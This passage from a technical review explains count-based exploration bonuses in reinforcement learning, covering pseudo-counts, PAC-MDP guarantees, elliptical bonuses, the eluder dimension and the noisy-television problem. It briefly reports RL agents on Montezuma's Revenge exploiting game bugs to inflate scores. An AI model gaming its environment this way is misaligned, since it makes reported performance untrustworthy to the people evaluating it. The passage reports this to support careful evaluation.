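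In one version of the experiment, the agent received a compact encoding of the objects in each visible cell. The count bonus reached the maximum return fastest in every environment. The difference was clearest in a 16-by-16 grid where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The count bonus solved this task and ICM solved it more slowly, while PPO alone, the entropy reward and the skill method struggled.

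In the other version, the agent saw a colour image of the same cells. A network reduced the image to 512 numbers, which SimHash turned into a code. The count bonus did poorly in most environments with this input. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to hash codes that missed important features and changed with irrelevant pixels.

Counting over the whole of training works less well when layouts change, because a position may have a high count from earlier layouts even though the agent has never been there in the current one. An episodic bonus avoids this by counting only visits within the current episode. Kayal and colleagues cite Wang and co-workers, who found that episodic bonuses matter more than whole-training bonuses on MiniGrid. They also cite Henaff and co-workers, who found that episodic bonuses tend to work better when episodes have little structure in common, and whole-training bonuses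 when they share more.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues that episodic counts need too much computation when states are complex and random. Episodic bonuses based on similarity need less memory, but early in training they tend to reward random or uninformative states.

### Montezuma's Revenge in 2026

Scores in the hundreds of thousands on Montezuma's Revenge come from a different kind of method. *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Taïga and colleagues cite its score as 400,000, about 80 times the best score in their own study. The comparison isn't on equal terms, because Go-Explore explored a deterministic version of the game before training a policy to cope with randomness.

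Go-Explore's archive groups similar situations into cells, much as a hash code does. *TopoExplore* (2026), which adopts Go-Explore's settings for Atari, defines each cell by the level, room, keys and position read from the game's memory. For Montezuma's Revenge, these settings give visit counts a weight of zero when choosing which cell to return to. They favour cells whose neighbours are missing from the archive, so even this count-like method relies on information other than visit counts in this game.

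*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also separates finding rewards from learning a policy, using a tree search. It tests the method on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture, as well as on robot tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search needed an added rule to stop it from exploiting a newly discovered bug. Go-Explore had found another bug in the game, which let the agent stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level. Evaluating a very high score in this game therefore requires checking how the agent obtained it.

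Lintunen and Machado claim that their agent, which doesn't use counts, achieves the best results on their ten difficult games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with the same settings throughout. Its largest gains were on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. RND remains a common baseline. *TopoExplore*, for example, trains it with PPO for 100 million frames.

### Why a bonus may make no difference

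When a bonus fails to raise the score, the game may not need it, the count may be poor, or the agent may be unable to learn from what the bonus leads it to find. The fix depends on which of these is the cause.

Lack of need is the easiest to recognise, because the agent already does well without a bonus. In Freeway, ε-greedy scored 32.3 after only 10 million frames and every method finished between 33 and 34, so there was almost nothing for a bonus to improve. Pitfall! and Solaris, by contrast, had room for improvement. Every agent finished below zero in Pitfall!, and in Solaris noisy networks scored 3,025 while no bonus reached even the 1,793 of ε-greedy.

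Testing whether inaccurate counts limit an agent requires changing the counting method while keeping the task and the agent the same. On Montezuma's Revenge, different bonuses gave similar results with the same agent, both in the study by Taïga and colleagues and in Lobel and colleagues' 12 runs per method. In a grid where Lobel and colleagues knew the true counts, the coin-flip bonus estimated them far more accurately than PixelCNN or RND did. Inaccurate counts may therefore not be what limits these agents on Montezuma's Revenge, although the coin-flip bonus may be less accurate in the game than in the grid.

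In language-model training, by contrast, the quality of the count clearly mattered, since Zhang and colleagues' bonus lowered accuracy when it also rewarded irrelevant text.

The MiniGrid experiment is hard to interpret because switching from codes to images changed the input to both the policy and the counter. Agents with the entropy reward still reached the goal from images in several runs on two of the tasks, so learning from images was possible there, and poor hash codes probably caused at least some of the failure. Testing an agent that sees images but receives bonuses from the true grid counts would show whether they did. Kayal and colleagues left the effect of other representations to future work.

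To find out whether an agent can use a bonus, researchers have to keep the bonus the same and change the learning algorithm. The 2016 experiments come close to this. With CTS pseudo-counts, the DQN agent scored far higher on Montezuma's Revenge than the A3C agent. Ostrovski and colleagues likewise found that in the hardest games, the bonus helped little without the mixed Monte Carlo update. The Rainbow agents didn't have this update, so they may have missed some of the benefit of their bonuses in the hard games, even though they used the bonuses well on Montezuma's Revenge. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) addresses the same problem more generally, noting that a deep agent has to compress its experience into a model before it can use that experience.

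Taïga and colleagues suggest almost the reverse, that Rainbow may already learn well enough without a bonus. Its replay system lets the agent train on a rare but important event many times without having to keep going back to it. This is only a possible explanation, which an experiment with the replay system switched off would test.

The way a bonus enters the agent's decisions also makes a difference. A bonus added to the reward raises the value of an action only after the agent has tried it or something similar. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a bonus to the value estimate when the agent chooses an action. Their program creates several random value functions f and gives each one an artificial reward:

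r = f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)

The discounted sum of these rewards is f(s, a), because all the later terms cancel. The correct value function for this reward is therefore f itself, so the program can measure the exact error of a network trained on it. The bonus is the largest error among the networks. It is usually large for untried actions and can shrink to zero with training.

This method did better than RND and two other methods on several classic exploration problems. Yasui (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using six small environments that were each difficult for a different reason. Methods that added a bonus to the value tended to explore much more effectively than those that added it to the reward. A reward bonus can therefore do poorly because of how the agent applies it rather than how well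 the agent counts.

For Pitfall!, the scores rule out only the explanation that the game doesn't need a bonus. Kayal and colleagues point out that the Atari study measured performance only by score and didn't measure exploration separately. A record of the places each agent reached would show whether the agent never found the treasure or found it but didn't learn from it. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues kept such a record for Montezuma's Revenge by counting the rooms their agent visited.

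## Why the guarantees do not survive function approximation

The PAC-MDP guarantee for MBIE-EB depends on exact counts, fixed outcome distributions, a large enough β, immediate replanning and a finite number of state-action pairs. An agent that plays Atari with a neural network and pseudo-counts meets none of these conditions. Some of these failures only slow the agent down, but others can end exploration before the agent finds the best policy.

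### Counts that are too high or too low

In the MBIE-EB proof, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a pair's average falls short by more than the bonus to exp(−2β²(1 − γ)²). Suppose the estimated count is N/p instead of N. The bonus is then √p times its proper size, which raises this probability to the power p. Ali Taïga and colleagues use this to calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens. In the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions, m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the total probability of failure changes as follows:

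| Estimated count | Limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Exact | 5% |
| 10% too high | 11% |
| 25% too high | 40% |
| 50% too high | Over 100% |

These are worst-case limits, so the real risk is probably lower. But an overestimate of 50% is enough to remove the guarantee entirely.

An underestimate is less harmful. If the estimated count is half the true one, the agent behaves as if β were √2 times as large. It needs twice as many visits before the bonuses are small enough, so the limit on the number of bad steps doubles. The agent explores for too long, but it still ends up with a near-optimal policy.

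The size of the error depends on the density model. Let μ be the true frequency of a pair and ρ the model's probability for it, with μ′ and ρ′ their values after one more visit. Suppose that ρ/μ always lies between a and b, and that (μ′ − μ)/(ρ′ − ρ) always lies between c and d. Ali Taïga and colleagues' second theorem then gives

a²c N ≤ N̂ ≤ b²d N

(The paper appears to print the second ratio upside down. A model whose probabilities rise too fast has pseudo-counts that are too low, and the bounds reflect this only with the ratio as written here.)

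Multiplying β by √(b²d) protects against the worst overestimate, but it can multiply the number of bad steps by up to b²d/(a²c). If a model's probabilities are within 10% of the true frequencies and its rate of learning is within a factor of two, the pseudo-count is between 0.4 and 2.4 times the true count. The correction then makes β about 1.6 times as large, and the agent may take up to six times as many bad steps. A designer must know all four constants to use the correction.

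### Exploring groups of states

The conditions are easier to meet for groups of similar states. Ali Taïga and colleagues analyse an agent that runs MBIE-EB on the groups as if each were a single state. Let g be the largest error in value that comes from treating the members of a group as identical. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is within 3g of optimal on all but about

|S_A|²|A| / (g³(1 − γ)⁶)

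steps, where |S_A| is the number of groups. If 1,000 states fall into 10 groups, the bound is 10,000 times smaller than the one for separate states at the same accuracy. In exchange, the agent may never get closer to the optimum than the grouping allows, however long it trains.

This result requires the members of a group to have similar rewards and similar probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. Cells in the same room often don't meet this requirement, because a step to the right leads into the next room only from the cell beside the door. This fits the agent's trouble crossing rooms in the nine-room experiment.

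Even with a sensible grouping, each state's pseudo-count exceeds the count of its whole group. If the group accounts for at most 1/k of all visits, the pseudo-count is at most 1 + 2/(k − 1) times the group's count, which is 1.22 times for k = 10 but 3 times for k = 2. The error is therefore small if the agent spreads its time widely, and Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest adding random actions to ensure this.

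Ali Taïga and colleagues also construct a problem where overestimated pseudo-counts do harm. Each episode lasts one step and begins in one of many equivalent states. Going left gives a reward of 0.001. Going right gives 100 with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward of 0.01 is ten times higher. If the agent has tried both actions equally often, the pseudo-count for each is nearly twice the true count for the group of states, and the bonus is about 30% too small. An agent that has not yet seen the rare reward may then settle for going left. They call the example pathological, but it shows that an overestimate can make the agent miss most of the available reward.

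### Density and uncertainty

Even a perfect density model measures how common a state is, not how uncertain its value is. The two match in a table because observing one state-action pair gives no information about any other. With function approximation, one observation can determine the value of states the agent has never seen.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a linear bandit. Each action is a vector x, and its expected reward is xᵀθ, where θ is an unknown vector that is the same for all actions. Suppose that θ has two components, that the agent's prior belief gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the noise in the rewards also has variance 1. After observing the actions x₁, …, xₙ, the covariance of the agent's belief about θ is

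(I + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If the agent has tried the action (1, 0) 100 times, the variance of the first component is 1/101 and that of the second is still 1. The uncertainty about the expected reward of an action (x, y) is therefore √(x²/101 + y²).

For comparison, take a density model that is a bell curve around (1, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction:

| Action | Density, relative to (1, 0) | Uncertainty about expected reward |
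|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| (0, 1) | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The density model rates (−1, 0) as the most novel of the four actions, but its expected reward is exactly the negative of the expected reward of (1, 0), which the agent already knows well. The model rates (0.87, 0.5) as almost as familiar as (1, 0), although the agent is five times as uncertain about it. A bonus based on density would therefore send the agent to (−1, 0), where it would learn almost nothing.

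Osband and colleagues conclude that density bonuses can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions even with an ideal state representation, because the density model does not learn from the task which differences between states matter. Their own agent trains several Q-networks instead of using counts. It adds a different fixed random function to each network's output and follows one network for a whole episode. The networks' predictions converge where there is plenty of data, and the random functions keep them different elsewhere. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this kind of training produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

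The bandit example assumes that rewards are linear in the features. If the features are wrong, the agent can be confident about an action it should have tested, and a density bonus might then be the safer choice.

### The coefficient in the proof and on Atari

The theorem's β for an Atari game is far larger than the 0.05 that Bellemare and colleagues used in their main experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1, 18 actions, and m and δ as before, the formula gives a β of about 1,900 for all 2¹⁰²⁴ states of the console's memory. Counting only the 2²⁸ states that an agent could visit during training lowers β to about 400, still 8,000 times as large as 0.05.

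With β = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an average falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most 0.9999995. The bonus gives essentially no protection against sampling error, so calling it a confidence width would be misleading. It works as an incentive to visit new screens, and the designer chooses its size by trial and error.

That may be all an agent needs when actions have nearly predictable results, because one visit then reveals most of what there is to know. An agent with a coefficient of 1,900 would ignore the game score for any realistic length of training, and neither value provides both a guarantee and a useful agent.

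### Untried actions

With a discount factor of 0.99, MBIE-EB assigns an untried action a value of 100, and replanning immediately propagates this optimistic value back to the states that lead to the action.

A deep agent with a reward bonus receives the bonus only after reaching a state, and then spreads it to earlier states over many updates, although a mixed Monte Carlo update speeds this up. Its value estimate for an untried action is whatever the network outputs. At the start of training this is usually close to zero, which is the lowest possible value if all rewards are positive.

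*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) gives an example of the consequences. An agent chooses between a left action that gives a reward of 0.1 and a right action that gives a reward of 1, and both Q-values start at zero. If its first random choice is left, that Q-value rises above zero while the other stays at zero. A greedy agent then goes left forever. A reward bonus makes this worse because it raises the value of the left action further. Random actions would eventually correct the mistake here, but in a long corridor the agent would need many of them in a row.

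Setting the network's initial output high is not a reliable remedy, because training on a few states also changes the output for others. Rashid and colleagues started ten networks at the same high output and trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the outputs did not stay high and differed greatly between networks.

Their algorithm, OPIQ (Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning), keeps the optimism outside the network by adding a count-based term to its output:

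Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

C sets the size of the term, and M sets how quickly it falls. In the example with two actions, let C = 1 and M = 2, and leave out the reward bonus. After the agent has tried the left action once and learned its reward, Q⁺ is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 for left and 0 + 1 = 1 for right. The agent tries the right action next, and Q⁺ for right becomes 1.25.

When the agent chooses an action, the extra term in Q⁺ makes untried actions more attractive. The agent also uses the highest Q⁺ in the next state to compute its learning target, so an untried action there raises the value of the move that led to it. This is called optimistic bootstrapping, and it gives the agent a reason to return to states where it hasn't tried every action. OPIQ also keeps the usual reward bonus of β/√N.

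In the tabular setting with episodes of H steps, Rashid and colleagues prove that if M is at least 1, OPIQ's regret is of order √(H⁴|S||A|T) up to logarithmic factors, the same as that of the optimistic Q-learning algorithm it is based on. They also prove that without either the optimistic choice of actions or the reward bonus, the agent's regret can grow in proportion to T on simple problems, which means it never stops losing reward compared with an optimal policy.

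The experiments isolate the effect of optimistic action selection. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, a DQN agent with a count-based reward bonus failed to find the goal. Adding the count term to its action selection, with no other change, let it succeed. RND, an optimistic initial output and the randomised-prior agent of Osband and colleagues also failed. So representing uncertainty about values instead of states did not solve this maze by itself.

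In theory, OPIQ shouldn't have needed its reward bonus in the maze, which has no randomness, but it did considerably worse without it. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes learning easier by giving the network a signal at every step.

In Montezuma's Revenge, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms in 50 million frames, more than any other method in the same study. The 2016 agent with CTS pseudo-counts had reached 15 rooms, also in 50 million frames, but the two agents differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. OPIQ needs a separate count for every action in every state, including actions it has never tried. If an untried action shares a count with a familiar one, the untried action's extra term shrinks and OPIQ is no longer optimistic about it.

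### Value bonuses without counts

Wahab and colleagues' 2026 method also makes untried actions attractive, but its value bonus comes from the errors of networks that learn random value functions.

Wahab and colleagues prove that a suitable scaling makes the initial value of any given state-action pair as high as the designer wants, with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, their argument needs at least eight random functions. The result covers only one pair at the start of training, so learning about some states could still lower the bonus for others before the agent reaches them.

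Their clearest test uses the treasure-chest grid with all rewards removed, and agents that store values in a table. An agent can reach 1,275 cells of the 50-by-50 grid. The value-bonus agent visited all of them within 10,000 episodes and needed only one random function. An agent with an RND reward bonus visited about 300 cells early on, then found new ones very slowly. Since no network was generalising between cells, the difference must lie in how each method produces and uses its bonus.

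Wahab and colleagues also trained the networks to copy the random functions directly, as RND does, instead of learning them step by step through rewards. This version explored less, probably because its errors vanished before the agent had finished learning its own values. Learning both in the same way keeps them at a similar pace, which Bellemare and colleagues had left as an open problem in 2016.

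The advantage largely disappeared on Atari. Over 25 million steps and three runs per game, the value bonus and RND performed about equally well in Breakout, Pong and Q*bert. RND was slightly ahead in Pitfall!, and no agent did well in Private Eye.

### A reward that keeps changing

A count-based bonus falls every time the agent collects it, so the total reward for the same action changes during training. This is harmless in MBIE-EB because the agent solves its equation exactly again with the latest counts. The proof also compares the agent's values with V*, which depends only on the task reward and never changes.

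A deep agent learns from stored experience and adjusts its values gradually, so its estimates lag behind the bonus. Suppose it has visited a state 100 times and stored the bonus 1/√N from each visit. The average stored bonus is 0.19, but the current bonus is 0.10. After 10,000 visits, the average is still twice the current bonus. An agent that trains on the stored bonuses therefore keeps overvaluing familiar states. OPIQ avoids this by recalculating the bonus from the latest counts whenever it trains on a stored step.

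Fresh bonuses solve only part of the problem. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that the agent can't see the counts that determine its reward, and compare this to a task whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. The best policy alternates, but an agent that sees only the current state can't tell whether the step is odd or even. Similarly, an explorer at a junction should enter whichever room it has visited less, but it can't see from the junction which one that is.

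SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration) adds the visit counts to the agent's input. The expanded input determines the bonus exactly, and the counts follow a fixed rule in which each visit adds one to the visited state's count and leaves the others unchanged. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, provided the original input already included everything else needed to predict the next state and reward.

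Including the counts in the state makes the set of states vastly larger. With 10 cells and counts from 0 to 100, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible combinations of counts. The Bayes-optimal planning that Kolter and Ng avoided is intractable for much the same reason. SOFE relies on a neural network to generalise across these combinations. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that networks will cope better with more states than with a changing reward.

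Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that SOFE improved exploration with exact counts, with pseudo-counts and with a bonus that encourages an even spread of visits. Their tests included tasks with sparse rewards, image observations, 3D navigation and layouts that change every episode. When a problem is too large for a table of counts, the agent needs a compact summary of its visits instead. Most pseudo-count methods do not provide one, because they only return a number for one state at a time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use a matrix of the feature vectors seen during the episode as the summary.

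SOFE makes the combined reward a fixed function of what the agent observes. It does not restore the PAC-MDP guarantee, which concerns only the task reward and still requires planning, accurate counts and a large β.

### Linear MDPs and the elliptical bonus

Guarantees return if the way the agent generalises matches the structure of the problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove this for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a known function φ describes each state-action pair by d numbers, and these determine both the reward and the transition probabilities:

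r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ  and  P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′)

The vectors θ and μ(s′) are unknown. In one special case, the next state is drawn from one of d fixed distributions, and the d entries of φ are the probabilities of drawing from each. For any policy in a linear MDP, the Q-values are a linear function of φ, so the agent only has to estimate d weights for each step of the episode, even if the number of states is infinite.

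Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), works backwards from the last step before each episode:

1. For every earlier visit to this step, it computes a target, the reward plus the highest Q-value in the state that followed.
2. It finds the weights w that best predict the targets from φ, with a small penalty λ on large weights.
3. It sets Q(s, a) to wᵀφ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), or to H if that is lower, where Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ and the sum covers the earlier visits.

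The second term in step 3 is the elliptical bonus. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of observations in the direction of φ. With λ = 1, Λ⁻¹ equals the covariance in the linear-bandit example, so the uncertainties in that table are elliptical bonuses. The untried action (−1, 0) has an effective count of 101 because the 100 trials of (1, 0) also reduce the uncertainty about its value.

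For a table, φ is a one-hot vector, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. It has a 1 in the coordinate of the current pair and zeros elsewhere. The bonus then reduces to a count in three steps:

- The matrix φᵢφᵢᵀ contains a single 1, on the diagonal at the position of the pair visited. Adding λI and the matrices from all visits gives a diagonal matrix whose entry for a pair with N visits is N + λ.
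- The inverse of a diagonal matrix has the inverse of each entry, so the entry for that pair in Λ⁻¹ is 1/(N + λ).
- Multiplying by the pair's one-hot vector on both sides picks out this entry, so φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1/(N + λ), and the bonus is β/√(N + λ).

The general algorithm also avoids the failures of a deep agent. It adds the bonus to the value of every action, tried or not, and replans completely before each episode. Its coefficient β is about dH, which is large enough to cover the sampling error.

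The argument now relies on a limited number of feature directions instead of a limited number of state-action pairs. Each new observation multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, and if each φ has length at most 1, the determinant can't exceed (λ + n/d)ᵈ after n observations. With λ = 1, this limits the sum of the squared bonuses (before multiplication by β) to about 1.45 d ln(1 + n/d). For d = 20 and a million observations, the sum is at most about 310. The agent can therefore receive a large bonus only a few thousand times, even if it never visits the same state twice.

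The proof has one difficulty that MBIE-EB's avoids. The targets in step 1 come from the agent's own value estimates, which depend on the same data, so they aren't independent draws around a fixed mean. Jin and colleagues solve this by proving that the error is small for all value functions the algorithm could produce at once. That is possible because a few parameters describe every such function. The resulting regret over T steps, with high probability, is of order

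√(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors

The numbers of states and actions don't appear in this bound, but it is weak for a table, where d equals |S||A| and the tabular algorithms do much better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves it to d√(H³K) for K episodes, which matches a known lower bound up to logarithms. With 100 features and 10 steps per episode, the older bound guarantees an average loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return after about 10¹⁰ episodes, and the newer one after about 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms.

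Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the linearity assumption could be strong in practice, so they also analyse problems in which the rewards and transition probabilities differ from a linear model by at most ζ. This error adds a term of order ζdHT to the regret bound. With d = 100 and H = 10, an error of only 0.001 makes the term as large as T, the most an agent could lose in T steps. A small departure from linearity can therefore make the bound useless, although actual performance may suffer much less.

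The elliptical bonus formula gives no guarantee by itself. For the guarantee to cover language-model methods that apply the bonus to hidden states, rewards and transitions would have to be linear in those states, and nobody has shown that they are.

### The eluder dimension

Many functions other than linear ones let an agent predict new values from old data. The eluder dimension measures how well a class of functions does so. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) uses it to extend the linear results.

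Suppose the agent has already seen a sequence of state-action pairs. A new pair is ε-dependent on them if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the old pairs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new pair. Otherwise the new pair is ε-independent, meaning that the old data don't determine its value to within ε. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

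Some values are:

| Class of functions | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| Table | At most \|S\|\|A\| |
| Linear in d features | Order d log(1/ε) |
| Quadratic in d features | Order d² log(1/ε) |
| An increasing curve applied to a linear function | Order dr² log(h/ε) |

In the last row, h is the curve's steepest slope and r is h divided by the gentlest slope. Even for a mild curve, r² can be large. For the S-shaped logistic function on inputs between −5 and 5, r is about 38, so r² is about 1,400.

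The bonus for a state-action pair comes from the width of the function class at that pair, which is the largest difference between the values that functions still fitting the data assign to it. In the linear case, this width is a multiple of the elliptical bonus. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound of √T times a polynomial in H and in a complexity measure that includes the eluder dimension.

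Wang and colleagues' main assumption is that the function class is closed under the Bellman equation, meaning that for any value function V with values between 0 and H, the class contains r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). They argue that this holds approximately for a sufficiently expressive class, such as deep networks. But the guarantee also requires a small eluder dimension, and more expressive classes tend to have larger ones.

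### Why neural networks fall outside these results

The eluder dimension of even very simple networks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A ReLU unit, the standard building block, outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold. A unit with a high threshold outputs zero everywhere except in one small region. The agent cannot detect such a unit from data outside that region, so it has to check every region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

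*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the eluder dimension of one-layer ReLU networks with d inputs is at least of order ε^−(d−1), where ε is the accuracy. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about a billion, ignoring constants. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) gives a separate lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R sets the scale of the functions.

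*Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out the effect on these regret bounds, which contain the square root of the product of the eluder dimension and T. With the usual choice of ε = 1/T, the eluder dimension is at least of order T^(d−1), so the bounds are at least of order T^(d/2). For two or more inputs (d ≥ 2), they grow at least as fast as T, and even an agent that never learns satisfies a bound of T.

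A better analysis of the same algorithms can't close this gap in the worst case. The 2021 work on nonlinear bandits also proves that any algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) samples to find the best action when the reward can be any one-layer ReLU network. Such a network can confine the reward to one small region, and trying actions outside that region gives almost no hint of where it is.

These results concern the hardest function that a network can represent. The reward in an actual game is presumably far more regular, and training tends to find some functions rather than others. Deep agents with bonuses have found rewards in Montezuma's Revenge that random play would almost never reach, which would be impossible if the game were as hard as the worst case. Explaining their success would require using properties of the game and the training process that the eluder dimension does not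 measure.

Wahab and colleagues (2026) still describe the theory of optimistic values as limited to linear function approximation. That leaves out general results such as those of Wang and colleagues, but it is a fair description for deep networks. Wahab and colleagues would like to prove that their own method's bonus falls to zero and that the agent settles on a greedy policy. Existing theory covers parts of the problem, such as learning the value of a fixed policy with certain kinds of network, but they know of no result that applies when the policy changes as the agent learns. In their experiments, the bonus always went to zero.

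## How the count representation is misled

A bonus can only be as good as the rule that decides which states share a count. This rule, the count representation, may be a density model, a hash function or a set of learned features. It can err by giving different states the same count, so that a new and important state looks familiar, or by giving separate counts to states that are equivalent for the task, so that familiar situations keep looking new. Reducing one error often increases the other.

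### Different states that share a count

In this example, invented for this report, each state has two binary features, and the agent has visited only states 00 and 11, equally often. The density model treats the features as independent and multiplies their frequencies.

Each feature has been 0 in half of the n steps so far and 1 in the other half. The model therefore gives state 01, which the agent has never visited, a probability of ρ = ½ × ½ = ¼. Training on 01 once would raise both of the relevant frequencies to (n/2 + 1)/(n + 1), so the recoding probability is

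ρ′ = ((n + 2) / (2(n + 1)))²

The pseudo-count formula then gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ) = n(3n + 4) / (4(2n + 3)) ≈ 3n/8

After 1,000 steps, the new state 01 has a pseudo-count of 375, the same as state 00, which the agent has visited 500 times. The 2016 Atari bonus, 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), should be 0.5 for a completely new state, but it is only 0.0026 for 01. The error grows with time because every further visit to 00 or 11 raises 01's pseudo-count.

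This matters when the task requires the new combination. Suppose the first digit is 1 when the player is in the key's room, and the second is 1 when the player holds the key. In state 00, the player is outside without the key, and in state 11, the player has just picked it up. The example ignores state 10, the moment before the pickup. In state 01, the player has carried the key out of the room and can now open a door elsewhere. The bonus gives the agent almost no incentive to reach this state.

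Proposition 1, the 2016 result on models that multiply separate factors, does not reveal this problem because its limit does not cover states the agent never visits, such as 01. For state 00, the ratio of pseudo-count to true count approaches ¾, a constant that the bonus coefficient can absorb.

A density model that predicts the second feature from the first avoids the mistake. If it starts each count at one half, the pseudo-count of 01 after 1,000 steps is about 0.5. But the CTS model for Atari predicts each pixel from only four neighbours, so it cannot directly relate a player on one side of the screen to a key icon on the other. Modelling more relationships also has a drawback, because a model that captured all of them would amount to a table of exact screens, which almost never repeat.

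Hash codes can cause the same error. On a black-and-white screen of 52 by 52 pixels, a key icon that changes five pixels turns the state vector by about 5 degrees. By the collision formula, a 16-bit SimHash code then has a 64% probability of staying the same. If the code doesn't change, the rooms on the way to the door have the same visit counts with the key as without it. A 256-bit code almost always changes when the key icon appears, but it also changes when a passing enemy changes five pixels.

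Hand-designed codes also merge states. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues showed this in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), using MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent receives a map made of symbols, a list of statistics including its position, and a text message. They tested NovelD, which gives a bonus based on RND errors, but only the first time a code appears in an episode.

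In one task, the agent must pick up a wand and zap it in the right direction. Most of the solution happens in one place, so a code that contains only the agent's position gives those steps the same count. NovelD failed with this code but succeeded when the code was the text message, because each correct step produces a new message, such as "you see here a brass wand".

Counting messages failed in some tasks where the agent has to cross a series of rooms. When the doors start closed, opening one produces a message that marks progress. When they start open, the agent can walk from room to room without seeing any message, so all those locations share a count. Henaff and colleagues found that this small change could make the bonus based on message counts fail completely, while the one based on position counts did well.

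### The noisy-television problem

The best-known example of the opposite error is the noisy-television problem. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) describes how a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck in random transitions that constantly produce new states. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random pictures. The pictures don't affect the task, but if each one has its own count, the agent can earn bonuses by standing in front of the screen.

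Bonuses based on prediction error have a similar weakness, but different televisions trigger it. A count bonus depends on how many distinct pictures there are, while a prediction bonus depends on whether the agent can learn to predict the next one. Suppose the agent has watched for 10,000 steps:

| What the television shows | Count bonus, 1/√N | Error in predicting the next picture |
|---|---|---|
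| Two pictures in random order | 0.014 | Stays high |
| A new random picture at every step | 1 | Stays high |
| A clock that never repeats a time | 1 | Can fall to zero |

RND's bonus is a prediction error, but it behaves like a count here. Its target depends only on the current picture, so two pictures shown in random order soon stop producing a bonus. A small set of pictures can still distract a count-based agent before the bonus runs out, as happens with the four-label display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment.

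Random static misleads a density model that treats pixels as independent less than it misleads a table of exact screens. For frames of 42 by 42 pixels with eight equally common shades, the independent-pixel approximation gives a pseudo-count of about n/12,348 after n frames. That is about 80 after a million frames, even though no frame has repeated, while the table still has a count of zero for each new frame. The independence assumption, which wrongly made state 01 look familiar, helps here because it makes new static look familiar too. It helps only partly, because after a million frames of static the agent still gets the same bonus as for a quiet room it has visited 80 times.

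*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured how a noisy room affects a PPO agent with RND. The noise lowered the agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL, a method that trains the agent to reach goals. The RND agent also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent.

The environment had only 371 states, counting each version of the noisy room separately, so the novelty could eventually run out, which may be why the success rate didn't fall further. The RND agent visited 91% of these states and the SGCRL agent 36%. Coverage here partly reflects time spent on states that differ only in noise, so it is a weaker sign of good exploration than it normally is.

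### Timers, moving objects and doors

Ordinary environments contain the same kind of distraction. The MiniHack statistics include a time counter, which makes nearly every observation in an episode unique. When Henaff and colleagues used the full observation as the code, NovelD failed on all but two of their 16 tasks. They note that a household robot would face the same difficulty with clocks, television screens and trees moving outside the window.

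According to Tang and colleagues, one entry in the console's memory in Montezuma's Revenge is a hidden timer that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again. A hash code that included this entry could treat each situation as 256 different states. Their hand-designed SmartHash leaves it out. A score display would have a similar effect, since a familiar room would look new whenever the score changed.

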